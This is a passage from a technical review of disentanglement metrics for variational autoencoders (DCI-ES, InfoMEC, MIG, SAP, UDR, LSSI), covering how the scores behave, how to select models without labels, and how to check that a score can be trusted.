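The result of a DCI evaluation depends on the probe. When Eastwood and Williams tested an ordinary VAE on images of teapots, it scored 0.67 for disentanglement with linear probes and 0.86 with random forests. The prediction error was 0.37 with linear probes and 0.09 with random forests. Both types of probe used the same latent code, so the linear probes had missed information that was there.

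Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, treat the capacity that a probe needs as a property worth measuring in its own right. They call it explicitness, E, and compute it for each factor as follows:

1. Train a series of probes of increasing capacity, such as trees of increasing depth.
2. Plot each probe's test loss against its capacity.
3. Measure the area between this curve and the lowest loss the code reaches, stopping at the capacity where it reaches it.
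4. Divide by the area of a triangle whose width is the full range of capacities and whose height is the difference between a baseline loss and the best possible loss. Subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the capacities are 1 to 5, the losses are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, and a constant guess has a loss of 1. The area under the curve is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70, and the triangle's area is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, so E = 1 − 0.70/2 = 0.65. If the simplest probe did as well as any other, E would be 1. A very noisy code can also score 1 because no probe can extract much from it, so E is meaningful only when read alongside informativeness.

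The framework also adds size, S, the number of factors divided by the number of latents. Larger codes tend to be easier to use. On the MPI3D photographs, which have seven factors, a plain autoencoder with 10 latents had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. With 500 latents, these rose to 1.0 and 0.93, but S fell from 0.7 to 0.01. Reporting S makes it clear that the gain came with a much larger code.

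The most useful part for diagnosis is a set of results that connect the scores to kinds of failure. With linear probes as the simplest ones, and under conditions on how the importances are measured, Eastwood and colleagues show the following:

- If D, C, I and E are all 1, and there are as many latents as factors, the code matches the factors up to order and sign.
- If D, C and I are 1 but E is lower, each latent is a nonlinear function of one factor.
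- If only I and E are 1, the code is an invertible linear mixture of the factors.

Code B fits the last description, since it has I = E = 1 and D = C = 0. These scores mean that the information is intact and that a linear map fitted to some labels should recover the factors.

InfoMEC, from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), replaces the estimates behind MIG and DCI. It has three scores: InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness.

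Binned estimates of mutual information change a lot with the choice of bins. For continuous latents, InfoMEC instead uses an estimator based on the distances between each point and its three nearest neighbours. It then divides each estimate by the factor's entropy, so that factors with different entropies, such as shape and position, count equally.

Inactive latents distort a plain average. InfoMEC removes any continuous latent whose range is less than a twentieth of the widest one.

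A gap between the top two entries ignores all the others. A latent with shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same gap as one with 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, although it mixes more factors. InfoM instead divides the largest entry by the sum, which gives 0.40 and 0.67. It averages this ratio over latents and rescales it so that the lowest possible value is 0:

InfoM = (average ratio − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

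InfoC does the same for each factor across the latents. In the example with position and shape, InfoM is 0.89 and InfoC is 0.56. InfoM is lower than Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity of 0.997 because their score squares the small entries, which makes them almost zero.

DCI with trees requires tuning the tree depth and fitting all latents jointly, which becomes slow for large codes. InfoM and InfoC need only pairwise measurements between a latent and a factor. InfoE uses linear models to predict factors from the whole code and measures how much they reduce prediction loss compared with a constant guess. For continuous factors, this measure is R².

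The paper's results on Shapes3D are some of the clearest evidence that reconstruction and informativeness do not reveal modularity. It kept only autoencoders with nearly perfect reconstructions, and scored them on 10,000 images:

| Model | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

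The last model, the paper's own QLAE, restricts each latent to ten learned values and strongly penalises large network weights. A linear probe could read the factors almost perfectly from both QLAE and the plain autoencoder, but QLAE's latents were nearly modular while the plain autoencoder's were mixed. QLAE's InfoC was lower partly because all the models had twice as many latents as factors, and a code with more active latents than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact.

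### Which scores appear together in 2026

Papers from 2026 rarely rely on a single score. The most common combination is DCI and MIG, to which some papers add other scores. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) adds the FactorVAE score and still estimates MIG from 10,000 images and 20 bins. *Decafs* (2026) adds the FactorVAE score and SAP. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for examining codes learned from several kinds of data, adds SAP and total correlation.

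*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) pairs DCI with modularity and also reports the mutual information between latents, using 30 bins instead of 20. *GDLAM* (2026) applies modularity, MIG and DCI outside the usual benchmarks, to codes for a robot arm's actions. Its factors are six continuous dimensions of the arm's movement and the state of the gripper.

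Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) report a real case of the split in the worked example in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*. Their model, LBM-VAE, learns to group latents so that a factor can span a group. On Shapes3D, it averaged 0.90 for DCI disentanglement and 0.45 for MIG, while the baseline with the best MIG scored 0.77 for DCI disentanglement and 0.62 for MIG. They explain that DCI disentanglement only requires each latent to serve one factor, whereas a high MIG requires each factor to be concentrated in one latent. The traversals partly support this explanation, since two latents both controlled the wall's colour, but another group still mixed the object's colour and shape with the floor's colour. The scores also varied across the ten seeds, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.18.

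*Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) uses InfoMEC but warns that a high average can hide a failure on particular factors. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) reports all the components of InfoMEC and DCI alongside the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the pixel error falls. On Shapes3D, the model with the most accurate reconstructions, at 44.8 decibels, had an InfoM of 0.6, while QLAE had the least accurate, at 36 decibels, but a higher InfoM of 0.8.

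The test protocol has changed less than the choice of scores. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still follows Locatello and colleagues in training without labels, using ten latent variables, and scoring the encoder's means. It trains each setting with ten random seeds.

### Choosing scores for a purpose

For a general description of a model, one score for each of the three properties is enough, preferably all from one framework. InfoMEC is the better default for continuous latents because it needs less tuning. DCI is more useful for comparison with other papers, as long as the report states the type of probe and how its settings were chosen. Using MIG, SAP and completeness together mostly measures compactness three times. The report should also include the full matrix of latents and factors alongside the averages, because it shows which factors are split, mixed or missing.

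If another program will use the whole code, for example to classify images, it hardly matters whether the factors line up with the axes. Informativeness and explicitness are the relevant scores, and code B is as good as code A. The probe should resemble the program that will use the code. A linear probe would underestimate how much a deep network can extract from the code, and a random forest would overestimate how much a linear classifier can.

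Modularity and compactness both matter if a person will read a property from a single latent. Compactness should count for less when a factor is an angle or a colour, which may need two or more latents. Kumar and colleagues suggest grouping correlated latents and computing SAP on the groups. The same idea works for MIG if one estimates the information each group shares with a factor.

Sometimes the main concern is keeping a nuisance factor from affecting a decision. For example, if a robot grasps objects by shape, its grasp should not depend on their colour. The interventional robustness score (IRS) of the few latents the robot uses, computed with shape held fixed and colour varied, is then more useful than an average over all factors. The score only covers colours that occur in the test data, and a single mislabelled image can lower it because the calculation takes a maximum.

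A test of an identifiability theorem should use a score that matches what the theorem guarantees. Joshi and colleagues point out that R² cannot distinguish a code that recovers each factor from one that recovers a linear mixture of the factors, so it suits a theorem that guarantees only the mixture. MCC suits a theorem that guarantees individual factors. If MCC is computed from rank correlations, it is also not lowered when a latent is a curved but steadily increasing function of its factor.

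Image editing needs one more test because all of these scores describe how the encoder responds to a change in the image, while changing a latent to resize an object depends on the decoder. In the model that Leeb and colleagues examined, the latent that correlated with size was not the one that changed it. For editing, modularity and compactness help find candidate latents. Testing them requires changing each candidate, decoding the result, and measuring the factors in the new images.

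## Comparing training runs when labels are scarce or absent

Most real data sets have no factor labels, so their users cannot compute these scores. They may still have to choose among dozens of trained models that differ in method, penalty strength and random seed. The largest test of whether people can choose well without labels is the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues, which also contains the impossibility theorem.

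### Twelve thousand models

The study covered six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which penalise correlations between the latents' means (version I) or between sampled latents (version II). Each method was run at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. For example, β ranged from 1 to 16 for the β-VAE, and γ from 10 to 100 for FactorVAE.

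The seven data sets were dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and three variants of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape. That makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, which would take about two and a half years to train and evaluate on a single graphics processor. In 2020 Locatello and colleagues added the interventional robustness score (IRS) and the MPI3D photographs, which brought the total to 14,400 models.

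The team used the same convolutional network with ten latents for all the models and trained each for 300,000 steps in batches of 64 images. They fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so no method could benefit from extra tuning.

### How much depends on the seed

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently the best. Runs with a poor penalty strength and a lucky random seed often scored higher than runs with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

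Locatello and colleagues found that a model's method alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over data sets and types of score. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. The standard deviation between seeds at one setting is therefore roughly 64% of the standard deviation across all models, since √0.41 = 0.64.

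These averages hide large differences between data sets. For the mutual information gap (MIG), the shares were:

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |
| Coloured dSprites | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| *The Scream* dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Noisy dSprites | 11% | 29% | 71% |

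SmallNORB and *The Scream* dSprites raise the averages a lot. Without these two datasets, the method explains 26% of the variance across all six scores, and method and strength together explain 50%. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on *The Scream* dSprites, and a single failing method can make the choice of method look more important than it is among the others.

The 2020 paper repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but the values in its table average 43% and 64%. Most of the increase comes from IRS, which depends much less on the seed than the other scores do.

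The shares also depend on which penalty strengths the team included. The seed would have accounted for more of the variance if all six had been close to the best value, and less if some had been extreme enough to make the latents collapse. The results are still a good reason to train with several seeds, because even the best setting can produce a poor model.

### Selecting by the training measurements

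The easiest way to choose a run without labels would be to use quantities that training already produces. Locatello and colleagues computed rank correlations between the disentanglement scores and four such quantities: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and the total correlation of sampled codes. The correlations they found were not consistent across data sets and scores, and they concluded that this approach is unlikely to work in practice. This is to be expected, because codes A and B can have the same values for all four quantities.

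The total correlation has a further problem, because it can be low for sampled codes and high for the means. To compare the two, the team encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian with covariance matrix S to the codes, and calculated

total correlation = ½ (Σⱼ ln Sⱼⱼ − ln |S|).

This version detects only linear dependence, so the latents may still be dependent when its value is low.

For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes on every data set but substantially raised the total correlation of the means. This rise was milder for FactorVAE. For DIP-VAE-I, the total correlation of the means was consistently low because the penalty applies to the means directly.

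Encoder noise can produce this pattern. Suppose the means of two latents each have a variance of 0.1 and have a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The sampled latents then each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.09. Their total correlation is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means. A stronger penalty usually adds noise, which makes the sampled latents less correlated but leaves the means correlated.

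Nearly collapsed latents can also distort the total correlation of the means, because the formula ignores scale. Two latents whose means barely vary can contribute as much as two that carry most of the information. It is therefore best to calculate the total correlation using only the means of the active latents.

### Borrowing settings from labelled data

Another option is to find a good method and penalty strength on a data set with labels, and use them on one without. Locatello and colleagues tested this as follows:

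1. Pick a seed, a score and a data set at random, and find the setting with the highest score among the models with that seed.
2. Take a model with the same setting but another seed, on the same data set or a different one.
3. Compare it with a randomly chosen model, using the same score or a different one.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the chosen setting does at least as well.

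| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 2020 figures are similar, at 81.9% when both stay the same and 52.7% when both change. Ties count as successes, so the 52.7% may be no better than chance.

Choosing a setting is worthwhile, as the top left figure shows, but it requires labels for the data set being used. Without them, most of the benefit disappears. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version. Gondal and colleagues had more success transferring settings from renderings to photographs of the same robot arm, so reusing settings probably works best when the two data sets show nearly the same thing. Even then, a reused setting does not help with choosing between seeds.

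### How far the scores agreed

All the disentanglement scores except modularity were strongly correlated with one another on dSprites and on its coloured and *Scream* versions, and mildly correlated on the other data sets. The most strongly correlated pairs were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, and MIG and DCI disentanglement. IRS, which Locatello and colleagues added in 2020, did not correlate strongly with the others.

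Scores that correlate highly across thousands of models can still disagree widely about particular ones. The 2020 paper shows traversals from two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled. One has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.94, so the two metrics would select different models.

To find the source of such differences, the team separated each score into two steps: estimating a matrix that relates latents to factors, and summarising it as one number. When they used the same matrix for every score, the MIG, SAP and DCI completeness summaries agreed closely, while DCI disentanglement agreed less with them, which matches the division between compactness and modularity. Estimating the matrix differently could also change the ranking of models, even with the same summary. The team recommends the DCI summary,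 ideally calculated from both tree-based importances and mutual information.

They also checked whether codes with higher disentanglement scores make the factors easier to learn from few examples. For each model, they trained classifiers to predict the factors from the code, and divided the accuracy with 100 training examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Some AnnealedVAE models had a high ratio only because their accuracy was poor with either amount of data.

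Shapes3D was a partial exception. Models with higher MIG and DCI scores did better there with 100 examples when the classifier used boosted trees. This makes sense because each split in a tree uses a single latent, so aligned axes help. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of the latents, which can undo a rotation.

### What the study leaves open

The study tested only one architecture, one batch size and one latent size, ten dimensions. The batch size of 64 was far below the 2,048 used in the original β-TCVAE work, although Chen and colleagues had found that small batches made little difference. Other penalty strengths might have changed how the methods ranked. The images were mostly synthetic and varied in a few independent factors, with every value of each factor equally common.

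These limits matter most for the comparison of methods. The finding about seeds is more secure, since Mathieu and colleagues and Zietlow and colleagues also saw large differences between runs with the same settings. The study showed that four common measurements fail as ways to choose a run without labels, but it did not test every possible measurement.

### Trusting runs that agree

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), which compares the runs with each other. They assume that disentangled runs resemble each other, while entangled runs each mix the factors differently. They base this assumption on work by Rolínek and colleagues, which suggests that a diagonal encoder tends to learn the same axes each time it succeeds.

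The method has four steps:

1. Train several seeds at each setting.
2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. Encode the same images with both models in a pair, and score how well their latents match one to one.
4. Take the median of a model's pairwise scores.

For step 3, Duan and colleagues scale the latents and fit a sparse linear regression (the lasso) that predicts each latent of one model from all the latents of the other. The absolute weights form a matrix R. For every latent with an average KL term above 0.01, they take the largest entry r in its row or column and calculate

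r² / (sum of the entries in that row or column).

The pairwise score is the average of these values over the active latents of both models. Reordering one model's latents or flipping their signs does not change the score.

If two runs both learn code A, each latent matches exactly one latent in the other run, and the score is 1. If one learns code A and the other learns code B, every weight is 0.71, and the score is 0.5/1.41 = 0.35. Two codes that differ by a rotation of 10 degrees score 0.84. With only two latents, runs rotated by random angles would still have a median score of about 0.65, because reordering and flipping the latents leaves at most 45 degrees between the runs. Calculating the score for random rotations therefore helps in judging whether a UDR value is high. Random rotations score lower when there are more latents.

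Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models trained with the same six methods on dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. Across the two data sets with full labels, UDR's average rank correlation with four supervised scores was 0.54. Comparing models across different settings as well raised this to 0.60. The supervised scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other.

A rank correlation of 0.54 is useful but far from decisive. If the two scores are roughly jointly Gaussian, the model with the higher UDR also has the higher supervised score in about 69% of pairs of models. Two supervised scores with a correlation of 0.67 would rank the models the same way in 74% of pairs.

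UDR does not need many comparisons. For β-VAEs on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. UDR also had a correlation of 0.8 with a measure of fairness in classification and 0.56 with how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learned a task.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement between runs shows that training keeps finding the same code, but that code may still be entangled. If every run learns code B with the same angle, UDR is 1. This can happen when a diagonal encoder favours mixed axes, as with the two lamps that light the same scene.

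Duan and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because a supervised score would penalise a model for describing colour, for example, differently from the labels, even if its description were just as valid. That is a good argument if any consistent description is acceptable, but someone who needs a latent for a particular factor still has to check that it exists.

UDR can also miss a good model, a failure that Duan and colleagues call the herd effect. Suppose that 20 of 50 runs learn the same disentangled code and the other 30 mix the factors in different ways. Each of the 20 disagrees with 30 of its 49 possible partners, so its median score is that of a mismatched pair. UDR is therefore least reliable when good runs are rare. The full table of pairwise scores helps, because a small group of runs that agree closely with each other will stand out even if their medians are low.

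Models that have lost factors can also score well on UDR. If every run keeps the object's size and drops its position, the remaining latents match perfectly across runs. More β-VAE models reached high UDR scores as β rose, and some of that increase could come from lost factors. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing models with the same number of active latents. It also helps to check the reconstructions for missing factors.

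*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposes another way to rank VAEs without labels and reports that its rankings correlate well with performance on later tasks. That correlation is useful to someone who cares about those tasks, but it is only indirect evidence about the latent axes, because many tasks can be done equally well with a rotated code.

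### An index of separate features

A more recent proposal looks at which parts of the output each latent changes. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, introduced the latent space separation index (LSSI) for tables of data as well as images. One version works as follows:

1. Run a traversal on each latent for many inputs, and record how much each output feature varies. A feature is a column of a table or a pixel of an image.
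2. Put the results in a matrix A, with one row per latent and one column per feature.
3. Repeat this for several training runs, match the latents across runs by the similarity of their rows, and average the matrices.
4. For every pair of latents, add up the absolute differences between their rows. Divide the total over all pairs by the total of the rows' own sums.
5. Multiply by two corrections, which lower the index if the latents affect few features or if one latent dominates.

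The index runs from 0, when the latents affect the same features equally, to 1, when no two latents share a feature.

For a table with one column for size and one for position, code A has an index of 1 and code B has an index of 0. LSSI can therefore detect a rotation without labels if different factors affect different features. DSReg relies on a similar assumption during training.

The assumption fails for many images. Suppose only two pixels change, one at the left edge of an object and one at the right. Growth brightens both pixels, while movement to the right darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one by the same amount. In code A, one latent controls size and the other controls position, so each changes both pixels equally and the index is 0. In code B, each latent combines size and position so that their effects cancel in one pixel and add up in the other. Each latent then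 controls a single edge, and the index is 1. LSSI would therefore rank code B above code A, even though code A is the one that separates size from position.

Lang and colleagues call LSSI a "non-causal proxy" for disentanglement, meaning that it does not show whether the latents correspond to the factors that produced the data. They checked it against two supervised scores on two synthetic tables with known factors, and report that a higher LSSI consistently went with higher supervised scores. Their results for the smaller table, which has 15 columns and four factors, do not fully support this:

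| Model | LSSI | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.891 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.544 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

bfVAE, the paper's own model, ranks first on every score, but the scores rank some other models differently. The β-VAE has the lowest LSSI but the third-highest FactorVAE score, and DIP-VAE-I has the third-highest LSSI but the lowest BetaVAE score. In the larger table, five of the six models got 0.99 or 1.00 on both supervised scores, so that comparison gives little evidence of how well LSSI ranks good models.

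On photographs of faces, the highest LSSI of any model was 0.116. Low values are expected because turning a head and changing the hair affect many of the same pixels. LSSI is more promising for tables whose columns belong to separate groups. Averaging over runs also makes it better suited to comparing settings than to choosing a seed.

### Choosing with a hundred labels

With a small number of labels, users can check whether the latents match the factors they care about, which they cannot do with label-free methods. Locatello and colleagues cite their separate 2020 study, which suggested that about 100 labelled examples may be enough to score models in practice. When they recalculated the scores with 100 examples, the rankings were much less stable than with 10,000. The FactorVAE score and IRS were the most stable, followed by DCI disentanglement and MIG. The first two need images with chosen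 factor values, so DCI and MIG are easier to use with an ordinary sample of labelled images.

A hundred labels are plenty to detect large differences. In code B, the correlation between a latent and a factor is 0.71, with a standard error of about 0.05 for 100 images. The correlation in code A is 1, which is nearly six standard errors away. Distinguishing two mediocre models may take many more labels.

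Scores designed for large samples can mislead on small ones. MIG with 20 bins and a factor with 32 values spreads the images over 640 cells, so with 100 images at least 540 cells are empty. A latent unrelated to the factor would then appear to share roughly 2 bits of information with it. Using fewer bins reduces this error, and factors with a natural order can be scored with a rank correlation, which needs no bins.

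Choosing the best of many runs also makes the chosen run look better than it is. If 50 runs all have a true correlation of 0.71, and their estimates have independent errors of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.82. Using one set of labelled images to choose the model and another to calculate the reported score avoids this bias.

Locatello and colleagues argue that studies of unsupervised methods should not select models with supervised scores, because anyone with enough labels to compute those scores could also use them in training. This is a fair rule for comparing methods, but someone who just needs a good model has no reason to follow it. They can use labels for both training and model selection, as long as they keep some for the final test.

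### Labels from a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can make labels much cheaper. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, used one to evaluate models of video. Their procedure can start without even a list of factors:

1. Show the vision-language model pairs of samples, and ask it to describe the differences.
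2. Have a language model group the answers into factors, such as hair colour or lighting, and discard the rare ones.
3. Collect a short list of possible values for each factor.
4. Ask the vision-language model to choose a value from the list for each sample.

Users can also add factors that the first two steps missed, then calculate the usual scores from the labels. They can also swap latents between two samples, decode the videos, and use the same model to check whether only the intended factor changed. This tests the decoder as well as the encoder, which matters for editing.

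Barami and colleagues checked the labels against human annotations on 100 samples from VoxCelebOne, a collection of videos of people talking. Accuracy was 100% for sex, 92% for background, 84% for hair colour, 81% for hair style, 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. They suggest that the lower figures reflect ambiguous images, which people also find hard to label. Newer vision-language models may do better, so it makes sense to measure accuracy again before relying on these figures.

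Barami and colleagues also ranked models by the average of four scores, once with the generated labels and once with the true ones. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on Sprites, a set of animated game characters, and on a video version of Shapes3D. This is encouraging, but both datasets are synthetic and the comparison covered only six methods. Choosing between seeds of one method is harder because the differences can be smaller. They ran no similar test on real videos, where even the best of their disentanglement models produced blurry results and failed to separate the factors.

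The kind of labelling error matters as much as the number of errors. If a factor has two equally common values and 20% of its labels are wrong at random, every latent's correlation with the factor shrinks to 0.6 times its true value, and the latents' ranking by correlation stays the same. But if shirt-colour labels are wrong mainly in dim light, they also carry information about the lighting. A latent that stores only lighting will then appear to store shirt colour too, and more generated labels will not correct the mistake.

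A sensible check is to label 100 or 200 images by hand, compare them with the generated labels, and see whether the errors for each factor depend on the other factors. If they don't, the generated labels can supply the larger sample that the scores need. When a factor's errors do depend on other factors, it is safer to choose a model using the hand-made labels.

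## Checking that a disentanglement score can be trusted

Even with accurate labels, a score can be low for a good code or high for a bad one. The most direct test is to compute the score for a code constructed by hand rather than learned, so that its relation to the factors is known exactly.

### Bins, probes and perfect codes

In *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021) built two ideal codes for four factors with 20 values each. One code had one latent per factor, and the other had two.

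| Score | One latent per factor | Two latents per factor |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE and modularity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MIG | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| DCI | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SAP | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A perfectly disentangled code scored close to zero on SAP, probably because SAP relied on a linear classifier, which has trouble separating one of 20 values along a line from the rest.

Binning can also keep a perfect latent from scoring 1. Suppose a latent equals the horizontal position in dSprites exactly. Position has 32 values, or 5 bits, but if the latent is divided into the usual 20 bins, 12 of them hold two positions each. The binned latent then shares only 4.25 bits with position, so its MIG is 0.85. With 10 bins it would be 0.66, while a perfect latent for shape, which has three values, would score 1 with either number of bins.

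Carbonneau and colleagues show that the shape of the relationship between a latent and its factor can also affect the score. They made each latent an increasing but strongly curved function of its factor, so most images landed in a few middle bins. Many scores fell, although the code was still perfectly modular and compact. Bins that hold equal numbers of images avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the values.

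Scores based on linear fits have a similar weakness. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example in which each latent is the 15th power of one factor. This loses no information, but SAP is 0.32. In another example, z₁ = s₁, z₃ = s₂, and z₂ is a useless mixture, s₁²⁵ + s₂²⁵. The paper reports a SAP of 0.98. Calculating it from the squared correlations gives 0.90, which is still high for a code with a fully mixed latent.

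Some other scores are too high for noisy codes. Carbonneau and colleagues gradually replaced a perfect code for eight factors with random numbers. When only noise was left, DCI with a lasso probe still gave more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. The lasso sets most of its weights to zero, and the few that stay nonzero by chance look like a clean pattern. Carbonneau and colleagues prefer random forests, which also handle curved relationships, but warn that a badly tuned forest overfits and makes a code look less modular than it is. They also found that the random forest version could be off by about 0.03 even with 10,000 images.

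Two quick runs reveal most of these problems. Scoring the true factor values as if they were the code gives the highest score the procedure can return, and scoring the real code against shuffled labels gives the score for a code unrelated to the factors. If halving or doubling the number of bins changes which model wins, the difference between the models is too small to rely on.

### Collapsed latents

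A latent in posterior collapse can still affect a score computed from the encoder's means. Suppose such a latent's mean is 0.01 times the position, with σ close to 1. The decoder receives almost pure noise, and the latent adds only 0.00005 nats to the KL term. But the bins used to estimate mutual information stretch from the smallest mean to the largest, so the latent appears to carry as much information as an active one. If another latent already stores the position properly, the gap in mutual information between the two disappears and the MIG for position drops to 0.

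In the text experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one whole model collapsed. Their ordinary VAE, trained on artificial sentences built from parts of speech, had a KL term of 0.01 nats and an average of 0.2 active latents out of eight. It still ranked in the top three on three of the six scores, and no other model did so on more.

A sensible rule is to drop every latent whose average KL term is below a threshold, such as 0.01 nats, and to use the same threshold for all models. This rule does not help with latents that encode real but unlabelled properties. When Carbonneau and colleagues scored a perfect code for eight factors using labels for only some of them, the modularity score and IRS both fell, although the code had not changed. For data with many unlabelled factors, DCI is safer because it gives little weight to latents that don't help predict the labelled factors.

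### Split factors and mixed latents

Carbonneau and colleagues scored perfectly modular codes of eight latents that held two or four copies of each factor:

| Score | Each factor in two latents | Each factor in four latents |
|---|---|---|
| MIG and SAP | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DCI completeness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI disentanglement, either probe | 1.0 | 1.0 |

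MIG and SAP cannot distinguish a factor copied into two latents from one copied into four. The lasso version misses the copies because it can predict the factor from just one of them. The random-forest version is the most useful, but its score depends on the size of the code. A factor split evenly over two latents scores 0.67 when the code has eight latents and 0.77 when it has 20.

Mixing can go unnoticed as well. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example with three independent Gaussian factors:

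- z₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.5s₃
- z₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 0.5s₃
- z₃ = 0.4s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.6s₃

No latent gets more than 53% of its variance from one factor, yet the FactorVAE score is a perfect 1. As with a partly rotated code, the score depends only on which latent varies least. In another example from the paper, each latent copies one of two factors, chosen at random for each image, and the BetaVAE score is 0.997.

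Many weak influences on a latent lower its DCI disentanglement score more than a single strong one with the same total importance, which may be the opposite of what a user wants. For example, a latent with 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of ten others scores 0.60. If the remaining 20% all belonged to a single other factor, it would score 0.79.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, avoid false perfect scores by deriving their measures from the definition of disentanglement. They measure how far a code is from the nearest modular one, so the result is zero if and only if the code is modular. Users still have to decide how much a distance above zero matters.

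Most scores also examine latents one at a time, so they can miss a factor that is encoded in a combination of latents, as Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*. Suppose a factor is 1 when exactly one of two binary latents is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two latents together determine the factor, even though neither alone carries any information about it.

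They propose two tests to catch this. Both start by assigning a different latent to each factor, so one latent cannot stand for two factors. Single-neuron classification measures how well the assigned latent alone predicts its factor, with chance performance scored as zero. Neuron knockout removes that latent and measures how much worse a small neural network predicts the factor from the remaining latents.

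For a β-VAE trained on Shapes3D, the assigned latents scored 20% on average, while a linear classifier using the whole code reached 79% and the neural network 99.8%. Removing the assigned latent lowered the network's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the other latents held most of the same information. They might hold a clean second copy, though, which would make the code less compact without mixing factors.

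Mahon and colleagues argue that their tests are also better at predicting whether a classifier can recognise new combinations of shape and size. Across 18 pairs of model and data set, the correlation with accuracy on these combinations was 0.85 for single-neuron classification and 0.57 for MIG. However, that accuracy was close to chance on two of the three data sets. On the third, Shapes3D, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.80 across only six models, so the evidence that single-neuron classification predicts better than MIG is weak.

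Splitting and merging can occur together in a trained model. Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, found that VAEs trained on dSprites tended to merge shape and scale into one latent and to spread position over several. The best FactorVAE score among the β-VAE variants in that study was 0.891. That score alone would reveal little about either problem, but the full table of latents against factors would show both.

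### Cyclic and correlated factors

Storing an angle as a sine and a cosine is often the best choice, but several scores penalise it. For a code that stored four angles this way, Carbonneau and colleagues got 0.0 for MIG and 0.6 for SAP. Informativeness was 1.0 with a random forest but 0.6 with a lasso, which is linear and so cannot fully recover an angle from its sine and cosine. The remedy is to give a linear probe the sine and cosine of the angle as its targets, and to group the two latents as Kumar and colleagues suggest.

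Symmetry also limits the score a model can reach. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder can recover its full orientation from the image. Scoring orientation separately for each shape shows whether a low score comes from the model or from the data.

Correlated factors can make an entangled code score higher than a disentangled one. Suppose size and position have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example. In the disentangled code A, the squared correlation of z₁ is 1 with size and 0.64 with position, so SAP is 0.36. In the entangled code B, z₂ has a squared correlation of 0.9 with both factors and z₁ has 0.1 with both, so SAP is 0.8.

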